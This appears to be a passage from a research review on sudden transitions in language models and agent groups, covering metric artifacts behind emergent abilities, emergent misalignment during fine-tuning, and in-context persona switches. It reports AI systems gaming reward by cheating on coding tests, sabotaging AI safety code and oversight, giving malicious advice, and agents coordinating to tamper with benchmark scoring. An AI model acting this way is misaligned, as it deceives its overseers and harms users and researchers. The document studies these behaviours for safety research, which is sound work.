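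Agents may also agree without influencing each other much. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of small models on a grid, fitted the influence between neighbors separately from each model's own bias. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to a true transition, with an influence of 0.35 compared with a critical value of about 0.44. But its bias was 2.8, eight times its influence. Agreement in these groups changed smoothly, and bias was its main driver.

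The same question arises in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). When 30 Claude agents in one experiment started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents that start together have little chance to copy each other, so in the model's terms this looks like a large h and is little evidence about K, although Anthropic presents it as a failure caused by conformity.

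The naming games leave out much of what real agents do. Every agent in a group runs on the same model, all options earn the same reward, and committed agents never change their choice. An agent with a task to complete may have good reason to reject a popular but useless convention. Most of the models tested are also old as of late 2026. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models tend to follow majorities more closely, so thresholds measured on older models may not apply to newer ones.

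### What testing one agent can reveal

Asking a single agent for its preference would not have revealed the collective biases in the naming game. In the group-size study by Flint and colleagues, single Llama agents favored one word of a pair, but groups of six or more favored the other. Anthropic found a similar gap in tasks where four agents each held part of the evidence. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, while groups of most models were right in 17% to 36% of cases and groups of Claude Mythos 5 in about 85%.

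A more thorough test of one agent can predict how a group will behave. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. The simulations closely matched groups of actual language models. De Marzo and colleagues also derived K and h from single answers to different majorities. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, a 2026 study of networks judging claims, transition points calculated from one agent's measured responses matched the observed ones in 15 of 16 cases.

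The tester also has to know what the agents will see. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that a model based on averages works when every agent sees the same summary of the whole group, but can fail when agents see only their neighbors. In an example from Passaro and colleagues, groups of 100,000 agents with the same GPT-4o response probabilities always settled on "she" when any two agents could meet, and always on "he" when each agent had only four neighbors.

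Real agents also read long messages and files, so nobody can test all their possible memories. A practical test could give one agent the same task many times while varying how many peers appear to support a bad action. If a small increase in apparent peer support made the agent much more likely to support the action, that would suggest that a group of such agents could tip.

### Evidence from deployed agents

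Agents have also acted as a group outside such games. In July 2026, according to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents used exploits that others had shared on a message board. The agents therefore influenced each other, but this doesn't establish a tipping point, because useful exploits can spread without any threshold, simply because they work.

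Congestion can also look like a tipping point. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a shared job queue, and the system accepted 117 of them. Agents that all retry when a queue is full can overload it even if they never imitate each other.

To show a tipping point in deployed agents, an operator would need to raise the share of agents behaving in a new way in small steps, then lower it in small steps, giving the other agents time to settle after each change. If the others jumped to the new behavior at one share on the way up and jumped back at a lower share on the way down, that would indicate hysteresis, especially if the jumps were sharper in larger groups. The operator would also need a comparison group whose agents could not see each other's behavior. If that group changed at the same moment, the more likely cause would be something all the agents shared,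 such as a model update.

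## Sudden change or threshold in the measurement

Many claims of sudden change in language models rest on a graph of a score against model size or training time. The shape of the graph depends on both the model and how its outputs are scored. A score with a pass mark can make steady improvement look like a jump, and averaging over many tasks can hide a real jump.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step independently succeeds with probability p, and an answer counts as correct only if all ten steps are right. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰.

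| Chance that one step is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong steps falls linearly as p rises, while the chance of a correct answer stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. The climb is steep but continuous, with a slope of 10p⁹ and so a Lipschitz constant of 10. However, a rule that passes every model with p above 0.9 and fails the rest has a jump at 0.9.

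A small test can make the climb look even more abrupt. A model with p = 0.5 gets one answer in 1,024 right. It scores zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

### Emergent abilities: the claim and the reply

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Their argument runs as follows:

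1. On many tasks, models below a certain size do no better than guessing, while larger models do much better.
2. A trend drawn through the smaller models would predict more guessing.
3. So nobody can predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and further scaling may produce more of them.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of what words mean in context, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of architecture.

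Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer rose with model size, even while their scores still looked random. But the researchers considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

The best-known reply came in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued:

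1. A model's error on each token falls smoothly as the model grows.
2. Some metrics turn this smooth fall into a sharp rise. Exact string match requires every token to be right. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.
3. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under these two metrics.
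4. So the jumps may come from the choice of metric, not from a fundamental change in the models.

As an example of the second premise, suppose the loss per token (the negative logarithm of the right token's probability) starts at 1 and falls to a third of its value with each tenfold increase in model size. The chance of getting one token right rises from 37% to 72%, 89% and 96%, while the chance of getting ten right in a row rises from almost zero to 4%, 33% and 69%. The point about classification can also be answered with multiple choice grade. If a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally likely, the grade changes from 0 to 1 when the right option's probability rises from 24% to 26%.

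Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, and the sharp improvement with model size became gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, for instance by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off.

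This is good evidence that scoring can create a jump, but weaker evidence that it created all the jumps. The 92% figure would mean little if the same two metrics also scored most of the tasks. The arithmetic tests used only four model sizes, and the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one, so the data could not show a jump between those two sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say language models may still have real emergent abilities.

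### Jumps under continuous metrics

Later studies looked for abrupt changes that still appear under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams throughout training and plotted the results against training loss instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the probabilities all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain value. Because the last two measures are continuous, a threshold in the scoring cannot explain this. The abrupt change was in the rate of improvement, though, with no jump in the measures themselves, just as a room's temperature starts to rise without jumping when the heater comes on.

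*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. The models learned addition and were then tested on problems of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two clusters even on a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer. This metric adds no jump of its own, because the maximum of a fixed set of Lipschitz functions is itself Lipschitz.

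With one run per model size, a jump may only mean that the larger model had a lucky seed. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the smaller model will fail and the larger one succeed in 42% of such comparisons.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and generated 30,000 characters of text at each checkpoint. Around steps 230 to 250, several measures of this text changed together while the training loss stayed smooth:

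- The average length of correct words (those found in the training text) rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.
- The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed.
- The number of correct words per block of 21 became more regular. Its variance divided by its mean settled below 1, the value for rare independent events. The same ratio for incorrect words rose toward 1.

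Hong and Hong argue that an artifact could not make so many independent, continuous measures change together. But the measures are not independent, since they all come from the same text. The model also generated that text by always choosing the most probable next character. This rule is itself a threshold, because the output switches from one character to another when their probabilities cross.

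The change in regularity may not be separate evidence, because rising accuracy alone can produce the pattern that Hong and Hong describe. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the rest, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

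The change may also be slower than "steps 230 to 250" suggests. In the study's snapshots, correct words were still scattered at step 300, and common words such as "you" and "the" became dominant only around step 350. The agreement between seeds shows that the change is repeatable for this model and text. But without measurements inside the network, the study cannot show whether anything there changed as quickly.

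### Phantom transitions

Even a continuous metric can be nearly flat in one range and steep in another. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax with temperature 1 turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose there are 100 tokens besides the right one, all with logits of zero. As the right token's logit rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8, its probability goes from 1% to 7%, 35%, 80% and 97%.

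Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that this effect explains apparent leaps during fine-tuning. They trained models on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close rival, such as "longing" and "yearning". After each training step, they calculated an order parameter from the tokens' probabilities and the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The order parameter is positive when the right word beats its rival. Two sentences show the contrast in a model with 360 million parameters:

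| | "longing" (rival: "yearning") | "purpose" (rival: "meaning") |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two embeddings | 0.847 | 0.303 |
| Step at which the right word took the lead | 9 | 10 |
| Largest change in one step, relative to the average | 33.7 times | 4.3 times |
| The same ratio with frozen embeddings | 4.2 times | 3.7 times |

The order parameter for "longing" barely moved at first and then jumped in a single step, while the one for "purpose" rose gradually throughout. But the measured gap between the logits of "longing" and "yearning" grew smoothly, increasing by only 0.009 at the step where the order parameter jumped. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jump exists only in the softmax.

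The softmax can hide slow progress in this way, but it cannot explain the whole leap. The probability of "longing" reportedly rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 in that one step, so its logit must have risen by at least 2.9 relative to that of some other token. The smooth gap in the study omits the lengths of the embedding vectors, which also affect the real logits. The size of the leap is also doubtful, because by the study's own formula this rise in probability could increase the order parameter by at most about 0.4, not the reported 0.69.

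The test with frozen embeddings used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The leaps disappeared in two of the three models compared but remained for all ten sentences in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and Prakash and Dontabhaktuni cannot explain why. Some leaps also occurred under LoRA in a fourth model, Pythia-70M. So a leap can occur without the embeddings changing. Something else inside the network may still have changed abruptly, because LoRA changes how the attention layers work.

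Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the size of the training steps. "Purpose" changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 but jumped at 0.00003. A fast, smooth change can take place within one training step and so look like a jump.

### Internal and behavioral change

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model's behavior and its internal workings need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. Their main example is grokking. A small network learning modular (clock) arithmetic soon gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Researchers worked out how the trained network solves the problems and found that the circuit responsible had grown gradually while accuracy on new examples was still low. Accuracy rose once this circuit dominated and the network lost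 the parts that had memorized answers.

In other cases the internal change is also abrupt. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how strongly these heads attended to the earlier B and how highly the model ranked B among all tokens. Both measures changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy rose slightly later because it counts only predictions that rank B first, so even an improvement from rank 50,257 to rank 2 doesn't change it.

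This transition was predictable despite being abrupt. If B is the number of text sequences in each training update and C the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) updates

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. An abrupt change can therefore be predictable, but Aoyama and colleagues had to fit the formula to earlier runs with induction heads, so it would not have predicted an ability that nobody had yet seen.

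A smooth curve can also hide real jumps. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which models learn many separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time. With a thousand equally important skills, the average score would never rise by more than a thousandth at once. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

### When the outcome is all or nothing

A threshold in the outcome can matter even if the underlying behavior changes smoothly. Two cars may brake almost identically, but if one stops 10 cm short of a pedestrian and the other needs 10 cm more than the available distance, only the second hits someone. Similarly, partial credit is of little use to someone who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly, so exact match is the right metric for them. If the steps are independent, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the success rate from about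 35% to 60%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task.

The two views are compatible. A smoother metric does not change when an agent will be able to complete a dangerous ten-step task, but it can give a safety team earlier warning. As the per-step success rate p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 across several models, success on the whole task rises only from 0.1% to 11%. The trend in p shows that much higher success rates on the whole task may be close.

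The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how errors are spread across tasks. If p is 1 on half of the tasks and 0.8 on the other half, it averages 0.9, but the agent completes 55% of the tasks instead of the 35% given by 0.9¹⁰. The team should therefore compare p¹⁰ with the actual success rate before relying on the forecast.

### A checklist for reported jumps

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives changes in the metric, the prompt and the part of the test examined, and whether a mechanism inside the model supports it. In practice, four checks are especially useful, including for disputed transitions in emergent misalignment:

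1. **Use a continuous metric.** Score the same outputs in a way that gives credit for partial progress, and use enough questions. A model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of even one success.
2. **Take finer steps.** Save more checkpoints, train models of intermediate sizes or lower the learning rate. If the largest change between neighboring points keeps shrinking as the spacing does, the curve is steep but continuous. If it stays the same size, a jump is more likely. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) cautions that widely spaced checkpoints may also make separate changes look simultaneous.
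3. **Train with several seeds.** Plot each run separately, because runs that jump at different times can average out to a gentle slope.
4. **Add an independent internal measure.** Calculate it from the network's weights or activations, not from the text used to score behavior, and choose it before the transition. If it jumps at the same point, the scoring is unlikely to be the cause. If it rises gradually beforehand, it may serve as a warning, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found nearly all such warnings in hindsight.

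## Sudden behavioral change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked open questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Neither did models trained on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so learning to write such code is not enough to cause the effect. The researchers named it emergent misalignment, and a later version of the study appeared in *Nature*.

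The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it by fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

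Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't show whether its behavior changed suddenly during training, or whether misalignment sets in abruptly as the share of harmful data rises.

### A rank-one adapter and its rotation

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reduced the fine-tuning to something small enough to watch. They used LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, and in the smallest version they attached a single adapter of rank one to a single weight matrix W. For an input x, the layer then computes

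Wx + α(a·x)b

where a and b are trained vectors and α is a fixed scale. The adapter measures how far x points along a, then adds that much of b to the output. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Whatever the adapter learns, it can push the layer's output only along b, so the researchers could follow the learning by following two vectors.

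One measure of how sharply a vector v turns at step t uses its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. It subtracts the position at t from each and takes the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if v moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angle turn and +1 if it reverses. If v moves at a steady speed, a 90-degree turn spread over 50 steps raises the cosine only to −0.99, while the same turn within one step raises it to 0. The measure therefore picks out fast turns, but it is also near 0 when v wanders at random, so a peak can mean that v briefly stopped moving in a consistent direction.

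Turner and colleagues reported that the misaligned direction forms within a narrow window of training steps, across several model families and sizes. During the transition, the gradient peaked and the adapter's vectors rotated. The transition was also visible in how misalignment changed when they scaled up the adapter.

Behavior can change slowly even when the rotation is fast, because the adapter's effect depends on the length of its vectors as well as their direction. If b rotates while it is still short, misaligned answers may increase only gradually as it lengthens. Scaling up the adapter compensates for the short vectors, so it can reveal an abrupt change that a user of the unscaled model would not notice.

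### Three peaks in one training run

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for the transition in the model's answers. Their method has two parts:

1. They sample answers to fixed prompts at many checkpoints. For each point in training, they measure how much the distribution of answers just before it differs from the distribution just after it. A peak marks where the answers are changing fastest.
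2. They have a language model rate the answers on a quality described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and repeat the comparison using only the ratings. This shows how much of the total change that quality captures.

The ratings come from the answers, so they cannot differ more than the answers do, and the share they capture is never above 100%. Each quality is an order parameter written in words.

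| Step | What peaks |
|---|---|
| 59 | Size of the gradient |
| 83 | Change in the distribution of answers |
| 97 | Change in alignment |

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 26% of the time on one set of prompts and 35% on the other. On the smaller set, alignment accounted for only 3% of the total change, and most of the rest was in other properties, such as style or length. The misalignment is still important. If fine-tuning reworded every answer and turned 3 in 100 from harmless to harmful, alignment would account for about 3% of the change by a simple measure, even though those three answers would matter most.

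The delay between the first peak and the others is plausible because the gradient relates to how fast the weights are changing, while the model's answers depend on how far the weights have moved in total. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that the delay grows with the logarithm of the model's capability and depends on the adapter's rank.

All three peaks come from a single training run. This is enough to show that the gradient can peak well before alignment changes, so a gradient peak does not reliably mark when the behavior changes. It can't show that the delay is usually 38 steps or that the peaks usually come in this order. Sampling more answers would locate each peak more precisely within this run but would not show how other runs differ.

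### Good and bad training in turn

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested the claims by repeatedly misaligning and realigning the same model. They started from a dataset of risky financial advice and generated safe answers to the same questions, which gave them 6,000 questions with one answer of each kind. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases that alternated between risky and safe answers, and tried both starting points. They ran the experiment with a rank-one adapter, as Turner and colleagues had, and with a rank-32 adapter on every type of weight matrix they targeted.

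At first, the results looked like extreme hysteresis, as if the model could be misaligned only once. The bad data misaligned it quickly, but 40 good examples were enough to realign it, and a second round of bad data did not misalign it again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to about the same length and repeated the experiment, the realigned model could be misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The model's apparent immunity had come from the difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety. They also conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled, although they describe the return of misalignment in the third phase more clearly.

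The length artifact may not explain every case of fast realignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code written for similar requests. Within 35 training steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, a different domain, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Ruling out length in these results too would require repeating the experiment with answers matched for length.

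Rao and colleagues also looked for the internal transition. With the rank-one adapter, the rotation measure peaked sharply around step 200 of the first bad phase, but the peak did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient spiked once, also around step 200, but they consider that spike spurious.

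The signal did not reproduce consistently, but this is weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues than it appears. Their claim was about fine-tuning an ordinary aligned model. Only the first bad phase of the bad-good-bad cycle matches that setup, and there was a peak in that phase. Rao and colleagues also compare a misalignment curve from the larger adapter with the rotation from the rank-one adapter. The two adapters had different learning rates, so their transitions need not coincide. The later phases do show that a rotation can occur without a change in alignment, so rotation cannot be used by itself to detect such a change.

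### Onset across seeds and models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using two random seeds for each open model. To separate emergent misalignment from the general degradation that any fine-tuning causes, they compared each model with one trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly. Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one. A study using a single seed could therefore have reported either the effect or its absence in those three models, depending on the seed.

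DeepSeek-V3.1's average alignment score stayed close to the secure-code model's until step 8 of about 40, then fell sharply. By step 8, the model had learned 93% of the insecure coding task with one seed and all of it with the other. Across all seven cases of misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable.

"Detectable" here means statistically significant, so the step at which misalignment becomes detectable depends partly on the number of answers tested. If the gap in alignment grew steadily from the start, testing four times as many answers would halve the smallest detectable gap and so halve the step at which misalignment seemed to begin. The curve for DeepSeek-V3.1 is better evidence of a late onset than the average over the seven cases, because the model's score was nearly flat before it fell.

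The onset of the change also varies between seeds. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. In Arnold and Lörch's experiment, variation between seeds could easily be larger than the 14 steps between their last two peaks.

All 12 models tested with reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. The late onset is therefore a feature of training on code, which has little in common with the test questions. The apparent minimum model size also depends on the data. Insecure code produced consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, but Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, produced it with harmful advice in models of 7 to 9 billion.

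Nghiem and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps in four models with three seeds each. They tracked how far the model's activations moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and trained a predictor to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from this movement. They defined a run as dangerous when more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the predicted rate passed 6% at the same checkpoint as the actual rate in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four.

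On this evidence, a model's internals and its behavior usually change at about the same time, though a delay of less than 10 steps could go undetected. The researchers also fitted the predictor to behavior, so its agreement with behavior is not independent evidence of a jump. In two of the four models, fine-tuning on harmless math problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, only less far, so the movement is not specific to harmful training.

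The width of the window depends on how the model is trained. The internal movement built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA, but leveled off within the first 10 when Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights. The amount of data in each step also varies. Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 examples per step, Rao and colleagues used about eight, and the realignment experiment at OpenAI used four. A transition that takes few steps may therefore still cover a thousand examples.

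Measuring progress by training loss instead of steps makes the change look more gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that in most cases misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss on the training data fell. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, so even a smooth relationship between misalignment and loss would look like a jump when plotted against steps. The researchers also tried different learning-rate schedules on the financial advice data, but none reached a similar loss with much better alignment.

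### Changing the data instead of the training time

Wang and colleagues tested whether misalignment also jumps as the share of bad answers in a fixed-size dataset rises. For code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the answers were insecure. For health advice, 25% was enough. Below those levels, the misalignment score was zero.

The model's activations had already begun to change when only 5% of the data was bad. One feature, a direction in the activations that is most active on text by morally questionable characters, became substantially more active. Wang and colleagues also showed that pushing the activations along this direction makes GPT-4o misaligned, and that pushing them the opposite way suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are consistent with a gradual internal change that shows in behavior only past a certain strength. But they tested only a few mixtures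 of good and bad data, so misaligned behavior could either rise steeply or jump between two of them.

The effect also varies gradually from prompt to prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 test prompts lay to the harmful training data in the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the layer that worked best, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Still, a model that had simply switched from good to evil would not show such a gradient.

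Format alone makes a large difference to the misalignment rate. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as functions to complete, and insecure code as conversations in which someone asks for advice. In both cases, the misalignment rate was higher in the advice format, with an average difference of 52.5%.

### Which claims survive

Several groups, using different models, data and judges, have shown that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, so this central finding is secure. How often it happens is much less certain, because the data format, the random seed and the choice of questions each make a large difference.

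Misalignment can also rise quickly during training. The sharp fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's average score is hard to attribute to a pass/fail threshold. Nobody has used more closely spaced checkpoints to show that the rise is discontinuous.

It remains plausible that small adapters trained from an ordinary model change internally within a narrow window of training. The evidence does not support treating a rotation or a gradient peak as a general sign that behavior has changed. Arnold and Lörch's sequence of peaks should be checked in several more runs, and claims that realignment is permanent or easily reversed should be tested on data with matched answer lengths.

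### When a model learns to cheat

In these experiments, the researchers chose the harmful examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports a case in which the model found the harmful behavior through reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or in additional training documents, and then trained it on real coding environments where the cheats worked. One cheat was to exit the program before the tests could fail.

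Researchers tracked how often a model cheated on code tests during training, alongside several measures of misalignment unrelated to passing those tests. Misalignment stayed low while the model solved problems honestly, then rose sharply on every measure when it learned to cheat. The trained model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, tried to sabotage it 12% of the time.

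Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same timing in an open-source version. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose when the models began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so more training alone was not the cause. In the models trained on additional documents, misalignment stopped increasing once they cheated on nearly every attempt.

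The training method helps explain this shape. It compares each attempt with others at the same problem and reinforces those that do better than average. If none of the attempts cheat, or all of them do, the comparison can't reinforce cheating. In an idealized version with large groups, the log-odds of cheating change in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that cheat. Cheating then takes about four times as long to rise from 0.1% to 1% of attempts as from 10% to 90%. A smooth learning rule therefore produces a long period with little cheating followed by a steep rise, and if the same updates cause misalignment, it will rise at the same time.

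The published curves can't show how abrupt the rise in cheating is. Jose and Stastny averaged several runs in which cheating began at different steps, which blurs any jump, and each run had only 24 steps.

Both teams also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The models still learned to cheat, but misalignment stayed much lower. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment was close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Since the reward was the same, what spread to other tasks depended on how the prompt framed the cheating. Jose and Stastny note that another open-source replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

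They also tried to give the model this framing in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning began, mainly because of one test.

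Models that learn to cheat do not always become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, so the main test alone would have shown no transition.

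## Language models that switch behavior without retraining

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a language model's behavior can also switch within a single conversation, while its weights stay fixed and only the context changes. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces the next token: its instructions, earlier messages, tool results and its own output so far.

Such a switch can come about in four ways:

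| Cause | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating evidence | Dozens of sample answers in the voice of a cynic | No single example matters much, but their number does |
| A specific trigger | An instruction to play a criminal | Removing that one item undoes the switch |
| An inferred situation | The conclusion that a task is only a test | Different clues have the same effect if they support the same conclusion |
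| A sampled word | "9" instead of "8" in the middle of a calculation | Rerunning the same context gives different outcomes |

These causes can combine. For example, a sampled word joins the context and then counts as evidence for everything that follows.

The definition of a discontinuity applies to a model's activations, which researchers can shift by any amount, but not directly to text, where the smallest possible edit is one token. The next-token probabilities vary continuously with the activations, though sometimes very steeply, and a discontinuity appears only when the program picks one token.

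### Evidence that accumulates

Suppose a model can answer in its ordinary mode or as a cynic. At first the odds of the cynical mode are 1 to 1,000. Each cynical answer in the context triples them, because a cynic is three times as likely to give such an answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds after n examples are 3ⁿ/1,000:

| Examples | Odds of the cynical mode | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
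| 4 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 10 | 59 | 98% |

Every example is equally strong evidence, but the first four raise the probability by 7 percentage points and the next four by about 80. If the program always picks the likelier mode, its behavior switches at the seventh example. Starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would shift the curve about six examples later.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this picture on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no answers in keeping with a persona that its training discourages, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Then they measured the probability that it would answer a new question as that persona would. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed direction to its activations. Their formula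 is

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and b is the initial log-odds. The constants a and γ scale the effects of steering and examples, respectively, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. In the cynic example, α = 0 and γ = ln 3.

In real models, evidence builds up more slowly than this. If α were 0.5 and the first example still tripled the odds, the probability would reach 7%, 42%, 87% and 98% after 16, 36, 64 and 100 examples instead of 4, 6, 8 and 10. The switch would still look sudden on a graph with a logarithmic axis, which researchers often use for such results.

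The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. For the number of examples needed to make the persona more likely than not, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The overall fit was just as good for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was also good (0.96) on a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news.

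High correlations are easy to get here, because any two S-shaped curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 at about the same place correlate strongly. The test also held back steering strengths but not example counts, so it doesn't show that the formula can predict behavior in longer contexts than those it was fitted to. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 sets of examples, which can smooth out abrupt switches, so the results don't show how abruptly behavior changes in a single conversation. They are good evidence that examples and steering add up in log-odds, although very strong steering broke this pattern and pushed the answers toward an even split between yes and no.

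### When a model's own output tips it

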